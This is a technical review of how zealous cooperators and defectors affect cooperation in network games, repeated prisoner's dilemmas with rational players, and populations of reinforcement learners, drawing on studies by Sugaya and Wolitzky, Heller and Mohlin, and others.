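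The closest evidence comes from ordinary cooperators, which, unlike zealots, can later defect. *Strategically positioning cooperators can facilitate the contagion of cooperation* compares six ways of placing the first cooperators in a network of defectors. A few well-placed cooperators spread cooperation faster and more easily than many poorly placed ones, but the best positions depended on the game, the network and the degree of competition. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026), where agents play in groups of two and three, placing the first cooperators at hubs let cooperation spread under less favourable payoffs.

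Hubs that seldom change their behaviour resemble zealots even more closely. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* examines a network of two linked hubs, each with many neighbours. Cooperation usually spreads to one hub, then its neighbours, then the other hub and finally everyone else. This process can fail if a hub copies a single defecting neighbour too early. When hubs update less often, a cooperating hub keeps cooperating long enough for its neighbours to follow. A zealous cooperator on a hub would remove the risk of early failure because it would never copy a defector.

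*NetworkGames* (2025) tested language-model agents with assigned personalities on a network. Both partners cooperated in about 40% of interactions when personalities were uniform, and in nearly 70% when the hubs had prosocial personalities. This is only suggestive evidence about zealots, because the prosocial agents were free to defect. The figures also include the hubs' own behaviour, so they do not show how much the other agents changed.

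A zealous defector on a hub could do a lot of damage to cooperation, because it earns a high payoff while its neighbours cooperate, and they are likely to copy it. Once they defect too, it earns almost nothing and they have little reason to keep copying it. The damage would last longest if some of its neighbours were zealous cooperators, because they would keep adding to its payoff by cooperating.

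## Zealous defectors in repeated games

Zealous defectors do little lasting damage in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where adaptive agents end up defecting anyway. But when players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation that zealous defectors may destroy. The damage depends mainly on whether the other players can direct their retaliation at the defectors.

Unless stated otherwise, each adaptive agent in this section chooses the strategy that earns it the most over the whole game, given what the others do, instead of copying another agent. The population is in a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. Economists call players fixed on one action or strategy commitment types. These include zealots, but can also include agents who are always honest, as in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), which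 traces this usage to a 1982 paper by Kreps and colleagues.

### Partners who recognise each other

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. After each round, they play another with probability 0.9, so they play ten rounds on average. A fraction z of all partners always defect, and the rest play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then repeating the other player's previous action. A new player doesn't know which kind of partner it has.

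Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. Against a zealous defector, a tit-for-tat player earns nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining nine, for a total of 9. A player that always defects earns 5 + 9 = 14 against tit-for-tat and 10 against a zealot. The average earnings are therefore

tit-for-tat: 30(1 − z) + 9z = 30 − 21z

always defecting: 14(1 − z) + 10z = 14 − 4z.

Tit-for-tat earns more as long as 16 > 17z, which means z can be as high as 16/17, or about 94%.

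| Zealous defectors z | Tit-for-tat earns | Always defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.2 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 10.1 | 10.2 |

The limit is high because a tit-for-tat player loses only one point by cooperating once with a zealot, but gains 16 points by cooperating with another tit-for-tat player. Shorter games lower the limit. If the chance of another round is δ, the limit is (4δ − 2)/(3δ − 1), which is 80% at δ = 0.75, 50% at δ = 0.6 and zero at δ = 0.5.

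This calculation compares only two strategies. When zealots are common, a player free to choose any strategy can do better by defecting in the first round and afterwards cooperating only with partners that cooperated in that round. Tit-for-tat retaliates once and then cooperates again, so this strategy scores only 0.7 points less than tit-for-tat would against a tit-for-tat partner, and 1 point more against a zealot. It beats tit-for-tat once zealots exceed 7/17 of the population, or 41%. If the other adaptive agents instead play grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a partner defects, the limit of 16/17 holds against every alternative.

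Retaliation against zealots lowers x, the adaptive cooperation rate, without reducing cooperation between adaptive agents. At z = 0.2, tit-for-tat players cooperate in 82% of their rounds because they stop cooperating with zealots after the first round. Every pair of adaptive agents still cooperates throughout, so the mutual cooperation rate is 100%. This rate no longer equals x squared because players treat zealots and adaptive agents differently.

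Even without zealots, cooperation is not guaranteed. If everyone else always defects, a player does best by defecting too. Tit-for-tat earns more than always defecting only if more than 1/17 (5.9%) of the population plays it. In this respect the repeated game resembles a stag hunt with a low tipping point. If zealous defectors make up a fifth of the population, the share of adaptive agents that must play tit-for-tat rises only from 5.9% to 7.4%.

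Zealous cooperators can be a greater threat to cooperation here than zealous defectors. A player that always defects earns 50 from a zealous cooperator, while a tit-for-tat player earns 30. If the rest of the population plays tit-for-tat, always defecting earns more than tit-for-tat once zealous cooperators exceed four ninths (about 44%) of the population.

### Reciprocity among agents that copy

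Shela and Arefin studied zealots of both kinds in evolutionary models of network reciprocity and four other mechanisms. The other four are direct reciprocity, in which partners who meet again reward or retaliate against each other, as in tit-for-tat; indirect reciprocity, which works through reputation; kin selection, which favours helping relatives; and group selection, which favours cooperative groups over others.

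With zealous cooperators, the populations in these models tended towards full cooperation or became unstable. Zealous defectors stabilised a mix of cooperation and defection under direct and indirect reciprocity. Under the other three mechanisms, they led to either a mix or full defection.

The tit-for-tat example shows how zealous defectors can produce a stable mix. Suppose adaptive agents choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting by the Fermi rule, comparing average payoffs per round at β = 1. If zealous defectors make up 20% of the population and most adaptive agents start with tit-for-tat, 87% of adaptive agents end up playing tit-for-tat and 13% always defect. Tit-for-tat earns more, but adaptive agents sometimes copy the zealots, who never stop defecting.

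By the same calculation, tit-for-tat can no longer sustain itself once zealous defectors exceed 27% of the population. The limit is 73% at β = 10 and 94% if agents compare the payoffs of the two strategies exactly. Reciprocity therefore protects cooperation much less when agents often copy a less successful strategy.

### Retaliating against strangers

Tit-for-tat fails if players meet in new random pairs each round and cannot recognise one another, because a victim of defection cannot find the defector again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that cooperation is still possible if everyone is rational. Each player cooperates until a partner defects and from then on defects against everyone. Its later partners respond in the same way, so defection spreads through the population.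 The threat of this spread deters players from defecting in the first place.

Contagion is fast because the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. In a simple calculation that ignores chance, one defection in a population of 1,000 leads 64% of players to defect after ten rounds and 98% after twelve. A population of a million takes only about ten rounds longer. Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that contagion can therefore deter defection in large groups even when players are not extremely patient.

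A player who has met a defector may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, to slow the contagion. According to lecture slides from Northwestern University (2023), a harsher punishment therefore strengthens the incentive to cooperate at the start but weakens the incentive to pass the punishment on. Ellison found a punishment that provides both incentives. One way to do this is to let the whole population return to cooperation from time to time, which also prevents a rare mistake from ending cooperation for good.

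A permanent defector is much more harmful than an occasional mistake because it restarts the contagion each time players return to cooperation. Ellison noted that one "crazy" player who always defected would ruin the scheme. If players know that a zealot is probably present, they expect defection to be spreading already, even if all their own partners have cooperated so far. They then have little reason to cooperate, since they expect to be punished anyway.

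### Why no strategy restores cooperation among strangers

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that, under their conditions, rational players almost always defect in every Nash equilibrium, so the problem is not specific to contagion.

The first premise is anonymity, which means that a player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others take each action, but not on who they are. Random pairing satisfies it if players must act before they know whom they face.

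Second, any player may be committed to defecting forever, and a defector must always earn at least c more than a cooperator in the same round, with all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Defectors do earn more in a large, randomly mixing prisoner's dilemma, because they meet nearly the same mix of partners as cooperators do.

The third premise is that nobody knows exactly how many players are committed defectors. For almost any number n, the chance of n committed defectors must be close to the chance of n + 1. This is true, for example, of a large population in which each player has an independent 1% chance of being a committed defector.

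Finally, the population must be large. The theorem holds no matter how patient the players are or how much they observe. Even if they can see everyone's past actions, anonymity prevents them from punishing a defector individually.

The proof considers a rational player who secretly adopts the zealots' strategy. If there are n real zealots, the population behaves exactly as it would with n + 1. Since n + 1 zealots were almost as likely as n to begin with, the other players have little evidence that anyone has switched and cannot respond much. The player therefore earns nearly as much as a real zealot. In a Nash equilibrium this switch cannot be profitable, so zealots can earn only slightly more than rational players. But zealots earn at least c more whenever rational players cooperate, so rational players can cooperate only rarely.

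Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how detectable the switch is with a quantity they call Δ, which is unrelated to the payoff gap in earlier sections. They compare the probability distribution of the number of defectors when the player follows its equilibrium strategy with the distribution when it always defects. Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of numbers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If players are zealots independently of one another, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of zealots among the other players.

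The theorem limits the average of x over the whole game to Δ(1 + c)/c. With this section's payoffs, c is 0.2 in a large population, so the limit is 6Δ.

| Expected number of zealous defectors | Δ | Upper limit on x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | none |
| 10 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.040 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 2% |

With one expected defector, Δ is about 1/e and the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, so it doesn't restrict cooperation. The limit first drops below 100% at about six expected defectors. For larger expected numbers m, Δ is close to 1/√(2πm). Actual cooperation may be lower than these limits.

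The limit on x depends on the number of zealous defectors and hardly at all on their share of the population. An expected 100 of them keep x below 24% whether the population is ten thousand or ten million. But when partners recognised each other, cooperation could survive even if nine in ten players were zealots.

In other economic models, a rational player can gain by imitating a commitment type (a player who follows a fixed strategy) because its opponents eventually respond in a way that benefits it, whereas in the 2020 model it gains because the others barely respond. The same reasoning applies to price-fixing among firms. If some firms might not know about the cartel and produce the competitive quantity, total industry profits fall towards zero as the number of firms grows.

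### Where the argument fails

If everyone knows that the number of committed defectors is even, Δ is 1 and the theorem is vacuous. If players can observe the total number of defectors, an odd total reveals that somebody has switched to defecting, and the others could punish the switch by all defecting. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this case "rather artificial", but Δ is also 1 if everyone knows the exact number of committed defectors. This is more plausible, for example when a company has deployed a known number of machines that always defect.

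The theorem also requires agents to mix fairly evenly. With this section's payoffs, it holds if every pair is less than 1.41 times as likely to meet as any other pair. On the previous section's lattices, most pairs never meet, so cooperators in a cluster can earn more than a defector elsewhere, which violates the second premise.

Adding zealous cooperators would not restore cooperation among rational players. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend their result to populations with several commitment types, and rational players still almost always defect if the number of permanent defectors is uncertain enough. But the result assumes that players recognise and take every profitable opportunity, and agents that learn by trial and error might not discover that they can defect unnoticed.

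### Punishments that reach only the defectors

Anonymity is often the least realistic assumption. If players recognise their partners, they can play grim trigger separately with each one. A zealous defector then loses the cooperation of everyone it meets, while the others keep cooperating with each other.

This works only if the same two players meet often enough. With the payoffs used here, defecting against a cooperative partner gains 2 points now and loses 2 at every later meeting, so a player must expect, on average, at least one more meeting with the same partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. If players change partners at random every round, this condition holds only in populations of up to 10 at δ = 0.9 and up to 100 at δ = 0.99. Zealots lower these limits slightly.

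In larger populations, other players would have to help punish defectors. Wolitzky describes a later theorem by Sugaya and himself showing that recognition alone does not make this possible. If each pair meets too rarely and every player has a small independent chance of being a permanent defector, rational players again end up defecting. The information needed to keep track of everyone grows with the population, but a player learns only one partner's action per round. Observing a few more players doesn't solve the problem, but gossip can, because partners who share their opinions of everyone else pass on much more information at each meeting.

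In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) find that a large population can sustain cooperation only if it can punish a defector by pushing their payoff below the population average. Otherwise, rational players prefer to act like the defectors, and cooperation collapses much as it does among strangers.

Voluntary rewards for contributors fail this test. Suppose players decide each round whether to work for a public good and can also send each other money. A player who shirks and sends nothing still benefits from everyone else's work. The others can reward one another, but these payments only move money within the group and do not raise its average. The shirker therefore earns more than average. Involuntary fines can work because they lower the shirker's payoff without costing the others as much.

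Rewards can also sustain cooperation if the person offering them is certain to pay. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a single wealthy employer, known to be rational, pays everyone who works. If there are many employers and each may be committed to paying nothing, the rational employers imitate the non-payers, so nobody has a reason to work.

Refusing to help defectors is another possible punishment, but it becomes weaker if cooperation also benefits bystanders. Suppose that helping a partner costs 1, gives the partner 3 and gives everyone else X. If m players help one another in pairs, each earns 3 − 1 from its own pair and X from each of the m − 2 other helpers. A defector whom nobody helps earns X from all m. The helpers earn more only if

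2 + (m − 2)X > mX, or X < 1.

If X is below 1, patient players who can observe everyone's actions can sustain cooperation. Rational players can identify themselves by cooperating in the first round, and the others then treat anyone who did not as a zealot. If X is above 1, defectors earn more than helpers, no matter how carefully the helpers choose whom to help. Refusing help is therefore a poor way to protect activities that mainly benefit the public at large.

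Some field evidence also suggests that penalties matter. Wolitzky discusses a study by Miguel and Gugerty of schools and wells in rural western Kenya. In ethnically diverse areas, schools had less funding, wells were in worse condition, and school committees put less pressure on parents who had not paid their fees. Miguel and Gugerty argue that communities can more easily impose social sanctions within an ethnic group than across groups. They did not measure how many people would never contribute, so their study does not test the theorems about zealots.

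### Records of past behaviour

When partners are unlikely to meet again, a record can replace personal recognition. Kandori showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. This requires someone to maintain the labels, or at least agreement on each person's label.

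*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) studies a less demanding arrangement, in which each player, before a game, sees k randomly chosen actions from its partner's past but not what the partner's opponents did. Players are infinitely patient, and the population is so large that partners never meet again. A small share of agents are committed to fixed strategies. These strategies may respond to the observed actions or choose at random, so the committed agents need not be zealots.

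Even a very small share of committed agents breaks earlier schemes for sustaining cooperation. These include contagion and schemes in which players earn the same from either action and are therefore willing to reward partners with good records and punish those with bad ones. Schemes of the second kind fail because, with committed agents present, a bad record suggests that the partner is more likely to defect. This usually changes how much a player gains by defecting, so players no longer earn the same from both actions.

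Whether cooperation can survive depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator (T − R) or against a defector (P − S). If T − R is larger, players gain most by defecting against partners with good records. A player that always defects then faces at least as much cooperation as anyone else and earns more from it. In Heller and Mohlin's main model, universal defection is then the only equilibrium that survives. In a version where strategies can also depend on time and on a player's own history, they prove only that full cooperation is impossible. T − R is the larger gain in the game used in this section, where it is 2 and P − S is 1.

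If P − S is larger, cooperation can survive when players see at least two of a partner's past actions. Everyone cooperates if the observed actions include no defections and defects if they include two or more. If they include exactly one, a share q of the players defect and the rest cooperate.

The share q of players who punish a single defection must be above zero but below 1/k. If everyone forgave single defections, a player could defect occasionally at almost no risk, since two defections would rarely turn up in the same sample. Each defection appears in k later samples on average, so it would provoke k more defections if everyone punished it, and defection would spread through the population.

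Heller and Mohlin work through an example with R = 1, S = −3, T = 2 and P = 0. Players see two past actions, and the committed agents choose at random. Among partners whose sample shows one defection, a third are committed agents, and these defect half the time. The rest almost always cooperate, so the overall chance that such a partner defects is 1/6. Defecting against it gains

3 × 1/6 + 1 × 5/6 = 4/3

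on average. This defection will appear in about two later samples, and each time there is a chance q that the new partner punishes it. Each punishment costs 4 points, the difference between earning 1 and losing 3. The expected cost is 8q, which equals the gain when q = 1/6.

At this value, each defection provokes an average of only one-third of another defection, so the chain of defections soon dies out. If 1% of the population are committed agents, the others still cooperate about 99.5% of the time.

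This result doesn't carry over directly to a population whose only committed agents are zealous defectors. The model requires at least one committed strategy that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. Every sample of two actions from a zealous defector contains two defections, so a sample with only one could come only from an ordinary player, such as one that had punished a zealot. That sample would give almost no information about whether the partner was about to defect, and the example depends on that information.

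The type of record also matters. The table gives Heller and Mohlin's conditions in terms of the four payoffs and applies them to this section's game.

| What players see of a partner's past | Cooperation can survive if | R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One action | T − R is below both P − S and R − P | No |
| Two or more actions | T − R is below P − S | No |
| Whether both players cooperated, in two or more games | T − R is below half of R − S | No |
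| Both players' actions, in two or more games | T − R is below half of R − S | No |
| Only actions taken against cooperators | Any prisoner's dilemma | Yes |

The last kind of record works best because it omits the punishment of defectors, so players can retaliate without looking like defectors themselves. A record that leaves out some behaviour can therefore protect cooperation in games where a fuller one cannot.

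Laboratory evidence fits some of this theory. Heller and Mohlin cite experiments in which people's behaviour matched neither contagion nor the schemes based on indifference, and they argue that their own rule seems consistent with experimental data. An experiment that added committed defectors and varied what players could see would provide stronger evidence.

Real records are also less reliable than those in the model. On many online marketplaces, a seller with bad ratings can rejoin under a new name. A zealous defector could do this repeatedly, so established members may treat all newcomers with suspicion. Wolitzky describes a remedy in which newcomers trade on unfavourable terms until they build up a record, so anyone who starts again faces those terms again. Ratings can also be dishonest. In eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007, researchers found strong evidence that sellers retaliated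 against buyers who rated them badly. This gave buyers a reason not to report bad sellers, and in 2008 eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings.

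## Agents that learn by reinforcement

A reinforcement learner finds its strategy by trial and error, whereas the rational players of the previous section know the game and work out their best strategy in advance. The learner tries each action, keeps track of what each one earns and comes to favour the action that earns more. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) contrasts this individual learning with evolutionary learning, in which strategies spread through a population.

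### How a learner differs from an imitator

In Q-learning, the most common algorithm in this literature, the learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of the value of each action a. When it takes that action and earns r, it replaces the estimate with

Q(a) + α[r + γ max Q − Q(a)],

where max Q is its highest estimate for the situation it is now in. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0, a payoff of 5 raises an estimate of 2 to 2.3. The learner usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but it sometimes explores by taking the other.

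The formula does not include other agents' strategies or earnings, so a learner does not imitate zealots. They can influence it only by changing what its own actions earn. Agents that learn by reinforcement and agents that imitate can behave quite differently in the same game. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Q-learners on a full lattice maintain some cooperation under conditions where cooperation among agents using the Fermi rule quickly dies out.

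### What zealots teach in a one-shot game

Both kinds of zealot teach defection to a learner that keeps no record of past rounds and cannot tell its partners apart. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, such a learner earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating against a zealous cooperator, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating against a zealous defector. Giving weight to future rewards does not change the result, because the term γ max Q is the same for both actions and their estimated values end up differing only by the immediate gain.

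Learners that explore still cooperate occasionally, and among them zealous cooperators do slightly more harm than zealous defectors. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies learners that cooperate with probability 1/(1 + exp[(Q(D) − Q(C))/temperature]), where a higher temperature means more exploration. The table applies this rule at a temperature of 1, after the Q estimates have settled.

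| Partner | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zealous cooperator | 3 | 5 | 12% |
| Another learner of the same kind | 0.7 | 1.9 | 23% |
| Zealous defector | 0 | 1 | 27% |

In a large, randomly mixing population of such learners, 20% zealous cooperators would lower x from 22.7% to 20.4%, and 20% zealous defectors would raise it to 23.4%. The direction of these changes depends on the payoffs. Here, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If the two gains were equal, zealots would have no effect.

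*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives a condition for mutual cooperation to be stable between two copies of a learner without memory:

ζ(R − T) + η(S − P) > 0,

where ζ is the probability that a copy that prefers cooperation actually cooperates, and η the probability that it defects while exploring. Both differences in brackets are negative in any prisoner's dilemma, so the condition always fails. It holds in this report's stag hunt, where R − T is 0.5 and S − P is −0.5, as long as the copies explore less than they exploit what they know.

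### When the learner has a memory

When learners remember the previous round, cooperating now can affect what the partner does next. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, let two learners keep separate estimates for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Three strategies can then be in equilibrium with themselves: always defecting, grim trigger, and win-stay-lose-shift. The last cooperates after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and defects otherwise.

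When two players use win-stay, lose-shift and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. But a learner that plays against zealots would abandon this strategy. Against a zealous defector, cooperating after mutual defection earns 0 instead of 1, so the learner gives up the move that restores cooperation. Defecting after mutual cooperation with a zealous cooperator earns 5 instead of 3 and brings no retaliation, so the learner also stops sustaining mutual cooperation.

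A reinforcement learner that keeps separate estimates for each partner can defect against zealots and still cooperate with everyone else. If it keeps only one set of estimates, it has to average over all its partners, so its experience with zealots also affects how it treats everyone else.

Learners that can leave their partners can develop something close to separate treatment. In *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026), 20 Q-learners played the same prisoner's dilemma. When they changed partners at random after every round, they soon learned to defect. When they could stay or leave, and remembered their current partner's last action, cooperation reached about 75% after five million episodes. Most learned to defect against a new partner, stay despite the first-round defection, cooperate from the second round on, and leave partners that kept defecting. The remaining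 defectors ended up paired mostly with one another.

Russell and colleagues included no zealots. Zealous defectors would at first be hard to spot in this population, because nearly everyone defects against a stranger. They could exploit a forgiving partner in the second round, but the partner could then leave. More memory would not necessarily help, since cooperation reached only about 60% when agents could learn separate rules for the first, second and later rounds.

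### Fixed agents that respond and fixed agents that don't

Few studies vary the number of zealots among reinforcement learners. The clearest recent example is one setting in a wider study by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025), *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*. They placed 10,000 agents on a square lattice to play a mild prisoner's dilemma in which defecting gains 0.1 per game. Some were Q-learners that could see how many agents in their neighbourhood had cooperated. The others followed a fixed rule, cooperating only if that number reached a threshold. When the threshold was zero, they always cooperated, which made them zealous cooperators.

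Without zealots, the learners cooperated about 47% of the time. As the share of zealous cooperators grew, the learners cooperated less and less, but total cooperation rose because the zealots' own cooperation more than made up for the learners' defection. Total cooperation is therefore a misleading measure of how zealots affect learners.

Fixed agents that cooperated only when enough of their neighbours did had a different effect. With a threshold of two, the learners' cooperation first rose with the number of fixed agents and fell only when these exceeded about 40% of the population. With a threshold of three, learners again cooperated more when fixed agents were few, apparently because a learner's own cooperation could be enough to make a fixed neighbour cooperate. With a threshold of four, the fixed agents mostly defected and the learners' cooperation eventually vanished. These agents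 come closest to zealous defectors, which the study did not include.

Zhao and colleagues also let every agent follow the fixed rule in a random share of rounds and learn in the rest. At a threshold of zero, this resembles a population of only Masuda's imperfect zealots. Cooperation in the learning rounds then persisted until the share of fixed-rule rounds was much higher, but dropped more sharply once it began to fall.

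An earlier study from the same group, *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), shows how much responsiveness matters. The study mixed Q-learners with "tit-for-tat" players, each of which repeats the last action of one randomly chosen neighbour. A population of only Q-learners reached 29% cooperation, and a population of only tit-for-tat players stayed at its starting level of about 50%. When tit-for-tat players made up more than 80% of a mixed population, almost all agents cooperated.

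The payoffs explain the contrast with zealots. A learner surrounded by four copying agents gives up 0.4 per round by cooperating, 0.1 in each game. Each neighbour then has a one in four chance of copying it, and a neighbour's cooperation is worth 1.1 to the learner. Cooperating therefore gains the learner about 1.1 in the next round, or 0.99 after discounting. A learner surrounded by zealous cooperators also gives up 0.4 but gains nothing, because zealots would have cooperated anyway.

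### Steering learners that use reputations

The best-known attempt to use fixed agents to steer learners predates this work. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) had ten Q-learners meet at random. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by an amount that varied between experiments. Each agent had a good or bad reputation. A central authority updated reputations by stern judging, a norm under which an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with a good partner or defecting against a bad one.

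This norm can sustain cooperation once agents use it. With a benefit of 5, evolutionary models of populations this small predict about 70 to 75% cooperation. But the learners mostly ignored reputations and defected, and the norm made almost no difference. Even with a benefit of 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Reputations turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, and the learners settled on its worse outcome.

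Anastassacos and colleagues made some agents permanent reciprocators, which cooperated only with partners in good standing. At a benefit of 5, cooperation rose sharply once about 20% of the population were reciprocators, and most learners adopted the same rule. The required share was the same in populations of other sizes.

A simple calculation gives the same figure. If a share s of partners are reciprocators and nobody else yet responds to reputation, a good reputation adds 5s to an agent's expected payoff in the next game. Cooperating with a good partner to keep that reputation lowers the agent's payoff by 1, so cooperation is worthwhile when s exceeds one fifth. If the benefit were 10 instead of 5, a share of about 10% would be enough.

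Zealous cooperators could not have had this effect, because they would give the benefit to every learner, regardless of its reputation. They would also lose their good standing whenever they helped a partner with a bad reputation. The 20% is therefore a critical mass of reciprocators and does not indicate how many zealots would be needed.

Changing the learners' rewards lowered the number of fixed agents needed for cooperation. Anastassacos and colleagues gave each learner an extra reward based on what its policy would earn against a copy of itself, which is 4 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. With this reward, 5% reciprocators were enough for at least 90% cooperation. However, the extra reward partly removes the dilemma because it makes agents less selfish.

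The task was much harder without a central authority. When the learners also had to learn how to assign reputations, fixing half the population produced only 30% cooperation among the rest. Adding the extra reward raised cooperation to about 80%.

Reputations can also affect how learners value their own payoffs. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), Q-learners on a lattice give more weight to their neighbours' payoffs when nearby reputations are high, and focus on their own payoffs when those reputations are low. A zealous defector would permanently lower the reputations around it, so it could make these learners more selfish even if none of them copied it.

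### Training against a varied pool

Fixed partners can also promote cooperation by teaching learners to adapt quickly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earned 1 each and two defectors earned 0, while a defector facing a cooperator earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Each network could base its next action on the whole history of the current game.

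A learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed partner. A fixed partner had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. All five were drawn at random between 0 and 1. Learners did not know which kind of partner they faced. The learners came to cooperate with one another under two training algorithms.

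Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection. In one test, they told the learner at the start which fixed policy it was facing, or that its partner was another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed partners. For one algorithm, this second test also replaced the initial training data, so it does not completely isolate the effect of removing the partners.

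To explain these results, they broke the process into three steps:

1. They trained a network against fixed partners only. It learned to recognise a partner's behaviour within a game and shift towards the best reply.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned extortion, which means inducing the partner to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gains. Under one algorithm it earned about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.
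3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then, as training continued, in the strategies they brought to new games.

In the full experiment, these effects occur together. Fixed partners reward a learner for adapting, and its readiness to adapt lets other learners influence it. When two learners can influence each other, cooperation becomes worth learning. A learner that already knows whom it is facing has no need to adapt during the game, so other learners cannot influence it in this way.

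The fixed partners help because they respond differently from one another. The simplest kind cooperates with a probability that depends only on the learner's last action. With these payoffs, the learner does better in the long run by cooperating with such a partner if doing so raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 0.5. About one in eight randomly drawn partners of this kind would meet this condition. The learner therefore gains by finding out which partners are worth cooperating with, and it can do so because a partner that isn't learning stays the same for long enough.

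A pool of only zealots would probably not have the same effect. Defection is the best reply to both kinds of zealot, so a learner would have no reason to tell them apart. Near-zealots were rare in the actual pool, where only about one partner in 100,000 had all five probabilities above 0.9. Weis and colleagues kept the share of games against fixed partners at one half, so their results do not show how many fixed partners are needed.

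The partners may not have to be completely fixed. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), learners with equal learning rates all ended up defecting unconditionally. When their learning rates differed, they arrived at generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. Slow learners stay close to their random starting strategies for longer, so they may serve as steady, varied partners for the faster ones, like those Weis and colleagues supplied by design.

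### Whether learned cooperation repairs itself

A stray defection does not always end cooperation between two learners. In *The resilience of cooperation in a dilemma game*, Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues calculated how long cooperation lasts between two Q-learners without memory. They used payoffs of R = 4.1, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, with a learning rate of 0.25 and no weight on future rewards. Each learner chose its lower-valued action in 5% of games.

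After a long period of mutual defection, two learners each value defection at about 1 and cooperation at about 0. If both happen to cooperate in the same game, each raises its estimate for cooperation to about 0.25 × 4.1 = 1.025. This is just above 1, so both prefer to cooperate, and their estimates for cooperation climb towards 4.1. If R were below 4, a single game of mutual cooperation would not raise the estimates above 1.

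Cooperation can then survive some defections. If the partner defects once, the learner's estimate for cooperation falls from 4.1 to 3.1, still well above its estimate for defection, and recovers as cooperation continues. The learner's own stray defections have a more lasting effect. Each one earns 5, and the first three raise the learner's estimate for defection from 1 to 2, then to 2.75 and 3.3. This estimate does not fall while both players cooperate. After three stray defections, a single defection by the partner makes the learner switch to defecting. If the partner never defects, the learner switches after its sixth stray defection.

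On this basis, Moriyama and colleagues calculated that mutual cooperation would last 86 games on average, and in their simulations it lasted 73. An earlier calculation, which assumed that any defection ended cooperation, had given only nine. Even so, both players cooperated in only 11% of the 100,000 simulated games. Cooperation seldom began, because two learners that prefer defection both cooperate by chance in only one game in 400.

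The same numbers apply if a zealot replaces one of the players. A learner that valued cooperation at 4.1 and defection at 1 would stop cooperating with a zealous defector after five games. It would also stop cooperating with a zealous cooperator, but only after about 120 games, the average number it needs to try defecting six times.

Cooperation between learners can last much longer than this without being stable. In one of Goll and colleagues' simulations, with a discount factor of 0.8, two learners seemed to have settled on mutual cooperation for about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and their behaviour swung back and forth indefinitely. A learner updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. While both learners cooperated, they hardly ever tried defecting, so they did not discover how high its payoff was.

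A zealous defector would expose the weakness much sooner. At that simulation's learning rate of 0.01, a learner whose partner always defected would lose half of its estimate for cooperation about every 350 steps. So the fact that cooperation between learners appeared stable for two million steps is not evidence that it could withstand a zealot.

Memory can make cooperation more stable. Meylahn and Schäfer had their learners explore forever, so that no strategy could last indefinitely, and measured the share of time spent on each. For some payoffs and learning parameters, the learners spent most of their time on cooperative strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer could predict fairly accurately when this would happen by comparing the gap between a learner's estimates for the two actions under win-stay, lose-shift with the gap under constant defection. The larger the gap, the less likely a run of bad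 luck is to reverse the learner's preference. These simulations contained only two learners, so they test resilience to random exploration but not to a partner that never stops defecting.

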